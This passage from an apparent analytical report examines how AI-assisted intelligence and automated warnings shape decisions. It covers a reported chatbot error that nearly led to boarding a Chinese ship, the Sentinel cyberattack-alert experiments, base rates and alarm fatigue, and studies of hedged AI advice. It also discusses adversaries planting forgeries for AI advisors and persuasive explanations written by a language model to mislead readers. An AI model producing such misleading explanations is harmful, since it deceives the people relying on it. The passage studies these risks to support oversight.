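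The analyst could lower the rating to allow for the suspicion. A "moderate" rating might then mean either that a mediocre model analysed sound data or that an excellent model analysed planted data. If the model is mediocre, an official should seek a second opinion on the same data. If the data may be planted, a second opinion on it is nearly useless, and the official should ask where the data came from.

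Hughes and colleagues do not expect officials to see the rating on its own. It helps the analyst choose a likelihood term and write the confidence statement, which could explain that someone may have planted the evidence. But that explanation could be lost in the earlier simplifications, and it does not fit under either accuracy or consistency. The scheme could add a third quantity, the probability that someone has manipulated this particular input. That would make the scheme slightly more complicated, but the analyst writing the final assessment would at least know about the suspicion.

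### Which layer should hold the warning?

Hughes and colleagues also recommend presenting information in layers. The main assessment should always make sense to a reader without technical knowledge, and further details about the model's performance and limitations should be available on request, perhaps in an annex. Experts would offer short, optional briefings on these limitations before high-stakes meetings. This layered approach would have suited the officials in the exercise, who disagreed about how much technical detail they needed.

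The layers work well for error rates, which an official can safely ignore if the analyst has already taken them into account. A suspicion of deception, however, may change what the official should do next. If analysts treat it as technical detail, most readers may never see it. Only a minority of the officials in the exercise asked for such detail, and in Wintle and colleagues' experiment on likelihood terms, fewer than half of the readers given a link to the official definitions clicked it. The suspicion therefore belongs in the main assessment, with the evidence for it in the annex.

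In a briefing, unlike in an annex, an official can ask what the analyst would conclude without the suspect evidence. But if briefings are optional, the officials who feel least confident about AI may be the most likely to skip them.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Unlike the officials in the British exercise, the commanders in the American case apparently did not know that they were dealing with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

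According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

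This was an error, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone had planted or altered the evidence. The story depends on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence for it.

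It isn't clear whether the intelligence report carried any caveats. Schuler does not mention a confidence level or a label showing that AI had helped to write it. Neither do The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Maritime Executive describes the report as formatted like any other and says officials realized its contents came from AI only when they examined it more closely, so a label was probably either missing or easy to overlook. The chatbot's original answer may have included some doubt that disappeared when the analyst had AI rewrite it, but none of these accounts gives the text of either version.

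The contrast with the British exercise suggests that officials scrutinize AI-based intelligence when they know it is AI-based. The evidence is weak, because the American commanders were also fighting a war and had to decide before the ship moved on. The cases also differ because the exercise tested people who receive intelligence, while in the American case the person who produced it missed the mistake too. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, a US business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. Users even followed the AI when they knew it was wrong. Cautious officials can't do much about this if analysts accept a chatbot's answer and present it as their own.

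An adversary could exploit the same process. A chatbot that searches open sources might pick up a false cargo listing planted for it to find, and the analyst could turn the result into an equally convincing report. That report would be harder to catch. Officials stopped the boarding by checking the underlying intelligence, which apparently did not support the chatbot's identification. If an adversary had planted the listing, the officials would have found it when they checked.

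The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, and they have no common standard for verifying the results. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. If each person asked one question a week that fed into a report, and one answer in 100,000 contained a serious error that nobody caught, 30 reports a week would contain such an error.

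### When to say that AI was involved

An obvious remedy is to label intelligence that AI has helped to produce. Participants in the British study generally agreed that most final assessments need to state only that analysts used AI. Hughes and colleagues think even this is unnecessary when AI played a minor part, such as checking a source that analysts already had. They worry that describing a particular tool could lead officials to give its output too much weight. But they recognize that in other cases the whole assessment may be invalid if the AI output is wrong, and they call for formal guidance on which cases call for disclosure.

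Once analysts use AI for nearly every report, a bare label such as "AI contributed to this assessment" will no longer help officials tell reports apart. The label could also make officials too suspicious. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a decision maker who disregards one AI system because a different one recently failed in public. The story of the Chinese ship may well have that effect.

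A better threshold is whether the judgement would change if the AI output were wrong. American analysts already have to state the assumptions on which an argument depends, and the correctness of a chatbot's identification is such an assumption. The report on the ship could have included a few sentences like these:

> An AI system inferred from the manifest that the cargo includes components for a nuclear weapons programme. Nobody has checked this inference against the manifest, and no other source supports it. Without the inference, we would have no reason to stop the ship.

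These sentences apply only if the analyst had no other evidence about the cargo. From them, the commander can see exactly what to check, and the check might have taken less time than launching the aircraft. When deception is a concern, the analyst should also state who could have altered the manifest, because checking the inference won't reveal a forged document.

### Proposals since the study

Hughes and colleagues wanted the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations. The 2025 British guidance attaches a supporting statement to each confidence rating, and an analyst could name an unchecked AI inference there as easily as a doubtful human source.

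The study also proposed that the government accredit AI systems for intelligence work if they meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and if their biases are recorded. Each organisation would then approve a system for particular uses. Accreditation might exclude models that are easy to manipulate. But it can't establish whether a later intercept is genuine, and officials who see that a system is accredited might assume that someone has checked the evidence too.

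American proposals have paid more attention to how analysts produce a judgement. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, distinguishes between evaluating how intelligence was produced and evaluating whether it is accurate and reliable. The distinction matters more now that models generate hypotheses and summarize evidence, which only people used to do. The report on the ship looked normal, and a reader could not have seen the problem without knowing how the analyst had produced it.

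The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the analyst's work. Finished reports usually leave out the alternative hypotheses and the analyst's doubts about sources. A log would preserve them, and AI makes it practical to record every step. In the ship case, anyone who opened such a log could have seen that the claim about the cargo began with a chatbot. But busy officials are unlikely to read logs, so somebody would still have to write a summary that includes the most important doubts. An adversary who obtained the log would also learn how the analysts weigh evidence and which forgeries might deceive them.

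Two other articles from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence bear on how analysts' use of such systems affects judgement. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision makers cannot watch a foreign missile site or attend another government's meetings, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe the world and make sense of it. If an analyst then delegates some of that work to an AI system, the official depends on a judgement that even the analyst may not fully understand. A warning about the evidence also has to pass through one more step before it reaches the official.

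In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is quick and easy to read, which gradually makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or hold back from a conclusion. These pressures rarely cause an immediate error, so an organisation may not notice them until something serious goes wrong. This is also an argument against relying on a single confidence rating, which is easy to read but may leave out the analyst's main reason for holding back.

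CIA deputy director Michael Ellis has said the agency will add classified AI assistants to its analysts' software over the next few years, according to Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report*. The assistants would draft key judgements and check work against the agency's analytic standards. This check could catch a missing confidence level or a vague likelihood term. It would be less likely to catch a false manifest, especially if the assistant checking the report relies on the same documents as the one that drafted it.

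AI may also make human sources harder to judge. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (*Studies in Intelligence*, March 2026) warns intelligence officers to watch for fabricators who use AI. Curveball could supply convincing technical detail because he was an engineer. A fabricator with no training could now ask a language model for the same kind of detail. If liars can supply such detail as easily as honest sources can, its likelihood ratio falls to one, and an advisor should give it no weight as evidence that the source is telling the truth.

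## How operators respond to an automated warning of attack

The British exercise left out deliberate tampering, but American researchers have tested how people respond to warnings of it. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), 32 US Air Force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle while an automated aid called Sentinel watched for cyberattacks. Sentinel is much simpler than an AI advisor, but its alert means much the same as a warning about the intercept at the port: someone hostile may control what the operator is looking at.

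### The Sentinel experiment

Sentinel looks for behaviour that makes little sense unless someone has tampered with the controls. *System-Aware Cybersecurity* (Beling, Horowitz and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a drone whose next waypoint changes without the drone having received a message to change it. Sentinel alerts the operator and, where possible, suggests ways to restore the system.

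Their slides also describe what appears to be the same experiment, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The vehicle was a remote-controlled truck, and the eight scenarios ranged from a training mission in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East. In some, Sentinel missed an attack, and in others it raised a false alarm. The researchers measured how suspicious the officers became, how good their decisions were and how long they took.

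| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel gives an alert | Suspicion rose | Suspicion did not rise; 95.3% of responses highly desirable |
| Sentinel gives no alert | Suspicion rose and responses were slower; 17.2% less desirable, 21.9% over-reliant | Ordinary operation |

*Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the research, found that alerts prompted the officers to search more widely for information. That search could then lead to suspicion, but an alert alone did not make them suspicious. After a false alert, the officers presumably looked at the truck, saw nothing wrong and carried on.

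Operators had more trouble when Sentinel missed an attack. They looked for more information, took longer and disagreed about what to do. Some showed over-reliance (following an automated aid when it is wrong) by treating the lack of an alert as an all-clear.

The percentages are consistent with 64 responses of each kind, from two scenarios for each of the 32 officers. On that count, 61 of the 64 responses to false alerts were highly desirable, while of the 64 to missed attacks, 11 were less desirable and 14 were over-reliant. Missed attacks therefore led to worse responses than false alerts, but this may depend on how easily the operator can check the warning. An officer who can watch a truck can quickly dismiss a false alert about it. The naval commander has only an old, cloudy photograph to compare with the intercept, so a false alert about the message could do much more damage.

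### What counts as suspicion

The experiment drew on a theory from *The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014), which reviewed research in fields from marketing to neurology. The paper defines state suspicion, a temporary condition rather than a personality trait, as three things happening at once: uncertainty, extra mental effort such as thinking of alternative explanations, and a belief that someone may have harmful intent. If the truck drifts to the left, the operator is uncertain why and may wonder whether the cause is a slope or a loose wheel. This is ordinary troubleshooting, and it becomes suspicion when the operator also thinks someone may be steering the truck on purpose.

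This could explain the results. After a false alert, the officer has been told of a possible attack but finds no odd behaviour to explain. When Sentinel misses an attack, there is odd behaviour to explain, but nothing has prompted the officer to think of an attacker. Bobko and colleagues also conclude that trust inhibits suspicion, so an officer who trusts Sentinel may be especially slow to suspect an attacker.

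An AI advisor that says "I'm not certain that the unit has moved" expresses only uncertainty, while "The adversary may have planted this message" also raises the possibility of deliberate deception. If the advisor gives a specific reason for suspicion, such as a call sign that the unit stopped using last month, the commander can investigate it. The Sentinel results suggest that people look for such a reason after an alert and may dismiss the alert if they can't find one. That served the officers well when the alert was false, but it would be dangerous if a forgery contained no visible mistakes.

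### Does suspicion make decisions worse?

In Beling and colleagues' early findings, more suspicious officers responded more slowly, raised more false alarms and missed more attacks. The researchers ask in their slides whether the military should prefer more or less suspicious operators, and these findings might seem to favour less suspicious ones.

But the correlation doesn't show that suspicion caused the bad decisions. Missed attacks raised suspicion and were also hard to handle, so the difficulty of the scenario could explain both the suspicion and the bad decisions. Gay and colleagues also counted response time as part of performance, and suspicion by definition involves extra thinking, which takes time. A better test would raise suspicion in only half of the officers, then give them all the same scenario.

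The sample is also small. With 14 of 64 responses over-reliant, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 33%, and the range should be wider because each officer probably contributed two responses. People may also take more risks with a truck in an experiment than with lives at stake.

Sentinel was also wrong far more often than a useful detector would be. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned follow-up study with drone pilots that has 12 scenarios, three for each combination of attack or no attack and alert or no alert. In this design, an alert is as likely without an attack as with one, so its likelihood ratio is one, and a pilot who knew the design should ignore Sentinel completely. Researchers need a balanced mix to get enough data on each situation, but operators who experience so many errors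 may learn to distrust an aid that would deserve more trust in the field.

In the drone plan's scenario, malicious software changes the drone's route while a second attack alters the pilot's display to hide the change. The pilot therefore can't confirm or dismiss an alert by looking at the screen. Most of this research doesn't include a falsified display. Including one brings the scenario much closer to the commander's problem than a truck that visibly malfunctions.

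A later report with the same title, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), expresses the hope that simulator training will teach pilots to stay appropriately suspicious even without an alert. This seems a better lesson from the missed attacks than that operators should be less suspicious.

### Telling people what to do about an attack

In earlier work on Sentinel, operators often didn't know how to respond to an alert. Kim and colleagues report that operators without dedicated preparation could not respond quickly or reliably choose a good remedy. Alshammari (2019), in *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, also concluded that Air Force operators need training to detect and respond to attacks.

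In *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, Lanigan (2025) tested how much simple instructions help drivers on a real road. Fifty people in Colorado drove a medium-sized truck along a 20-mile route. About halfway, a researcher in the passenger seat triggered an attack on the dashboard. The speedometer dropped to zero, every warning light came on and a tone beeped twice a second. The brakes and other controls still worked.

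One group had heard nothing about cyberattacks. A second was warned before setting off that an attack was possible. The third received the same warning, along with instructions to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over.

| | No warning | Warning only | Warning and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 30.29 seconds | 16.12 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| Ordinary drivers who stopped | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
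| Professional drivers who stopped | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |

Reaction times improved from each group to the next, but only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The gap between a warning alone and a warning with instructions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.366). The evidence that instructions help is much stronger in the stopping rates of ordinary drivers, which rose from three in ten to all ten. Most professional drivers stopped anyway, perhaps because their training had taught them what to do.

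Since the instructions told drivers to pull over, the stopping rate partly measures obedience. Stopping was sensible here, but because every driver in the study experienced an attack, the experiment can't show whether warned drivers would also pull over for a harmless fault. Lanigan explains the concern using signal detection theory, which distinguishes people's ability to tell real threats from false ones from their readiness to call something a threat. A driver who expects an attack may blame an attacker for a warning light that only means the truck needs maintenance. A general warning could make people more likely to suspect an attack without making them better at recognizing one.

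Assignment to the groups was also not fully random. Lanigan filled the group without a warning first, so that its members would not hear about the attack from others, and then randomly assigned the remaining drivers to the other two. Still, the results are consistent with a simulator study by Parker and colleagues (2022), which, according to Lanigan, found that forewarned drivers reacted more appropriately.

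Telling the commander that "the message may be a plant" resembles the warning the second group received. Adding "so send a drone over the port before rerouting" makes it closer to the third group's. The comparison is imperfect because pulling over is usually safe, while neither of the commander's choices is.

### How often an alert is right

Whether people should act on an alert also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without one. It handles 10,000 cases, of which 1% are attacks:

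| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No attack | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, are correct. The detector is good, but cases without an attack are so numerous that the small share it wrongly flags makes up most of the alerts. This is Bayes' rule again, with a likelihood ratio of 19 applied to a very low prior.

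A better detector helps less than one might expect. Australian researchers tested an algorithm on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle and stopped 99% of attacks with a false positive rate below 2%, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks*. Taking those figures as 99% and 2%, the results for different rates of attack are:

| Share of cases that are attacks | Alerts that are right (95% and 5%) | Alerts that are right (99% and 2%) |
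|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 98% |
| 10% | 68% | 85% |
| 1% | 16% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

A detector's advertised accuracy is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an alert unless the reader also knows how often attacks occur. The planned drone version of Sentinel would have shown pilots the number of similar past attacks. That count would help, but pilots would also need the number of flights, because seven attacks in 100 flights is a much higher rate than seven in 100,000. An AI advisor could do the calculation itself and report a 16% chance of tampering instead of just issuing an alert.

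If the only options are to stop the mission or continue, a 16% chance of attack justifies stopping when continuing under attack would do more than about five times as much harm as stopping for a false alarm. If a quick check is available, the operator should usually check first.

### Alarm fatigue

People who have heard many false alarms may respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them, which is often called alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. In the example where 1% of cases are attacked, there is about a 17% chance that an operator's first ten alerts are all false.

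Even partial fatigue can undo much of the benefit of a good detector. If operators come to ignore half of all alerts, they will act on fewer than 48 of the 100 attacks, although the detector catches 95. Raising the alert threshold might improve the overall result. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 80% of attacks but gives false alarms in 1% of other cases. It would produce 179 alerts instead of 590, and 45% of them would correspond to real attacks. If operators then acted on every alert, they would respond to 80 attacks.

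The Sentinel experiment can't show whether fatigue sets in, because each officer probably saw only two false alerts. The officers responded very well to those alerts, but they might not keep doing so through months of duty.

An adversary can also cause fatigue deliberately, as the Germans did with their daily jamming of British radar in 1942. Against an AI advisor, an adversary could plant obvious forgeries that contain harmless information. Each would justify an alert, but investigators would find that nothing important depended on it. The commander might have stopped reading the alerts by the time the forged message about the missiles arrived. Counting these alerts as correct in the detector's record would hide the problem, so an advisor should also track how often its alerts changed a decision.

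### What the absence of a warning means

An operator who usually receives warnings will draw conclusions when none comes. In the example where 1% of cases are attacks, only 5 of the 9,410 cases without an alert are attacks, so assuming there was no attack would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. People would probably learn to rely on the absence of an alert more than the officers did in an experiment where Sentinel often missed attacks, and they would then be unprepared for the rare attack that was missed.

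A missing alert can make people more likely to act. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch video from fleets of three to nine automated vehicles and call for help when one got stuck. The border of a vehicle's video normally turned amber once the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds, but the researchers withheld this signal during one vehicle's last stop in each trial. Participants then called for help more often, whether or not the vehicle needed it. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

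The amber border partly reassured participants, because they had learned that it meant the vehicle had probably stopped only temporarily. Its absence suggested that the vehicle had failed to detect its own situation. The experiment had no adversary, and the signal was always missing at the end of a trial, when participants may have been behaving differently anyway. Bogg and Birrell's participants could also see a timer and knew when the border should change, whereas Sentinel's operators had no way to know that an alert was due, and some took its absence as an all-clear. The commander is in the same position as Sentinel's operators, because nothing visible happens when an advisor overlooks a forgery.

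If an AI advisor gives no warning about the intercept, it may have checked the intercept and found nothing, or it may never have checked. It could remove this ambiguity by always reporting the result of its check, even when it finds nothing. Bogg and Birrell recommend something similar for vehicles, where the vehicle sends a message when all is well and none when it is unsure. It would be safer for an advisor to report in both cases, so that the commander would treat a missing report as a fault.

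The report on the check also has to state how likely the check was to find a forgery, because "We found no sign of tampering" can be true whether that chance was high or low. Before any check, the probability that the intercept is a plant is 56%, and the likelihood that the unit has moved is 52%. If the advisor runs a detector that catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages, and it finds nothing, the probability of a plant falls to 6% and the likelihood of a move rises to 76%. But if the adversary has practised against the same detector until the detector catches only 20% of the forgeries, the probability of a plant falls only to 51% and the likelihood of a move rises only to 54%.

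The University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* page describes a project begun in 2025, with a US Army partner, to design alerts that help operators respond quickly and accurately to attacks without overloading them. In earlier trials, according to Beling and colleagues, drone operators at Creech Air Force Base asked how they would know that the warning aid Sentinel was not itself under attack. An attacker who controlled Sentinel could block its alerts or send a false all-clear. If it reported regularly, operators would notice when it stopped working, but they would need a check that did not pass through Sentinel to find out whether someone had taken it over.

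## How users read hedged advice from AI

A warning aid like Sentinel can only raise an alert or stay silent, but an AI advisor can word its doubt in many ways and explain why. Researchers have tested some of these wordings on people, mostly with ordinary questions about medicine, trivia or house prices.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One group saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. All four groups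 could search the web.

| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. The differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, probably because 93% of their answers drew on their own web searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers without hedges.

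The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. The hedges helped by making people more careful with an unreliable AI. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same for a better AI, random hedging would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This threshold is rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

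Hedging some answers may also have made people more careful with the rest. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. A commander who reads a warning about one intercept might likewise become more suspicious of other reports, which would be useful if those reports came through the same channel but harmful if they were independent.

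Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty. Most said it could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it wanted to seem human, protect its credibility or avoid liability. The reported reasons do not include tampering, so a commander who reads only "I'm not sure" may not suspect deception.

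The wording affected these explanations. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed poor information or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3% for first-person hedges). People who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7%, against 7.4%). This is a problem for an advisor that suspects a planted message, because first-person hedges, which had the stronger effect, also draw attention away from the evidence. "I suspect that the adversary planted this message" might avoid the problem by naming the cause in the first person. In its design guidance, Microsoft gives developers first-person hedges as an example, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

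Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", so "pretty sure" may have made people rely on an answer less. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and the neutral phrase could easily be chance, though the difference between 4% and 88% could not.

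Hedges had a much smaller effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people agreed with 73% of the AI's answers that had a first-person hedge. That figure overstates how much people relied on the AI, because people who never saw its answers still gave the same answer 58% of the time.

### What readers think the model knows

A model's text can leave out useful information the model has about its own errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They asked 301 people in the United States to read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

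Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' confidence was higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers call the difference between the models' calibration and the readers' the calibration gap. The models they used (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, and readers may have become more wary since.

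In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of each explanation and the confidence it expressed. Readers sensibly gave higher estimates after "I am sure" than after "I am not sure", but they also gave higher estimates to longer explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest kind stated only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

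Explaining a suspicion at length may have a drawback. If an advisor spends three paragraphs describing an intercepted message about a unit's move before mentioning that the message may have been planted, the commander may become more confident that the unit has moved. In Duke's experiments on military judgements, explaining the source of an analyst's uncertainty helped readers respond to it, which suggests that some added text is worthwhile. Added text is probably safest when it explains the doubt rather than repeating the suspect evidence.

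Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most readers lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

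In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people could look things up, and hedging improved their answers. Together, the two results suggest that hedging helps mainly when readers have another way to find the truth. A warning about the intercept will therefore help the commander more if a drone is available to check the port.

When an AI advisor's wording matches its confidence, users also pick up its mistakes. If a forged message has made the advisor 95% sure that a unit has moved, a commander who reads that confidence correctly will be 95% sure too.

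### Chance, ignorance and deception

The reason for the doubt might matter as well as its size. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, ran two experiments on whether people respond differently to uncertainty caused by chance and uncertainty caused by an AI's ignorance. In the first, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's price range for each and could then revise their estimates. The ranges varied from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's central estimate. Half of the participants learned that the uncertainty came from natural variation in prices, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had to pass a test on this explanation before starting. (The second experiment showed both kinds of uncertainty at once.)

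The researchers measured how far people moved toward the middle of the AI's range:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and then answers $380,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.8. People gave the advice less weight as the range widened, but the cause of the uncertainty made no significant difference. The decline was about 50% steeper when the cause was the AI's ignorance. This could be chance (p = 0.08), but a larger experiment might confirm it.

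*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found that the source of uncertainty did affect trust, in an experiment where 240 people predicted health insurance costs. The two results are compatible, because people may trust an advisor less and still follow its advice, particularly if they have no better source.

Uncertainty about suspected deception is more a matter of ignorance than of chance, because the commander could in principle find out whether the intercept is genuine. But if the advisor reported only a "gap in knowledge", the commander might reasonably ask for more intercepts from the same channel, which the adversary may control.

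The uncertainty is also distributed differently. A range of house prices suggests that the middle is the best guess and that small errors are more likely than large ones. The port likelihood would instead jump to 79% or 30% once the commander knew whether the message was genuine. Neither of Holstein and colleagues' explanations mentioned an opponent, but in Bobko and colleagues' theory, uncertainty becomes suspicion partly through a belief in harmful intent. Holstein and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that a warning of deception would have no effect of its own.

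In the house-price experiment, people also moved less toward the middle of the range when their first guess already fell inside it. If an advisor reports a likelihood between 43% and 67%, a commander who already thinks it is 45% and another who thinks it is 65% could both take the range as support for their views and make opposite choices.

### Numbers, bars and traffic lights

Numbers helped readers interpret official probability terms, and they seem to help with AI advice too. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people were asked to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw an AI's ranked list of labels, and about half also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside each label. The probabilities and bars raised accuracy from 52% to 57%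 without making people significantly more confident. Always choosing the AI's first label would have scored 59%, so even the people who saw the probabilities did slightly worse than the AI alone.

A comparison of two displays gave less consistent results. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people answer customers' e-mails by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and marked each with either a decimal score or a traffic light. The AI's first choice was wrong for two of the ten e-mails, and in both cases the correct reply was second:

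| Scores of the AI's first and second choices | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the correct reply to the first e-mail. For the second, two yellow lights may have prompted people to compare the replies themselves, while the decimals still ranked one reply highest. These explanations rest on two e-mails whose difficulty the researchers did not control, and the researchers could not explain why the groups also differed on a third. The displays did not significantly affect how demanding people found the work.

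In the port example, decimals of 0.52 and 0.48 would make "moved" look like the winner, while two yellow lights would suggest a near tie that deserves checking. But the lights would look the same whether the cause was a cloudy photograph or a possible forgery. With either display, the advisor would still need to explain its doubts about the message in a sentence.

Exact numbers can also suggest too much precision. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025), a review of research on how people communicate uncertainty, notes that readers usually take round figures as approximate and others as precise. A figure of 52% therefore looks more exact than it is, because it depends on the advisor's rough estimate of the probability of deception. But rounding to 50% would put the likelihood exactly on the commander's break-even point. The advisor could keep the figure and explain its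 weakness by saying "about 52%, which depends heavily on our guess about the message."

Words alone are worse because people interpret them so differently. The review cites research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also read "possible" as more likely when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though both were equally common. A commander might therefore read "It is possible that the message is a plant" as more probable simply because the consequences are serious.

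Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that people check a language model's answers differently depending on how finely it marks its uncertainty. They also found that the markings can lead people to rely on the model and its cues instead of checking. An advisor that highlights one doubtful sentence may therefore make the rest of its report look safe.

Developers also can't judge hedges by how much users like them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment with 210 people, hedged messages from an AI led to some of the best decisions, but people found them among the least smooth to work with. The interaction felt smoothest in the version where people approved nearly everything the AI proposed. A company that chose wording by user satisfaction might remove the hedges that were preventing mistakes.

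### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Most of these experiments involved honest explanations. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested explanations designed to mislead. They gave each of 205 people 40 questions, along with an AI's answer and explanation for each question. Ten answers were correct and had sound explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was based on.

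| Average trust | Wrong answer, adversarial explanation | Correct answer, sound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 4.38 | 4.75 |
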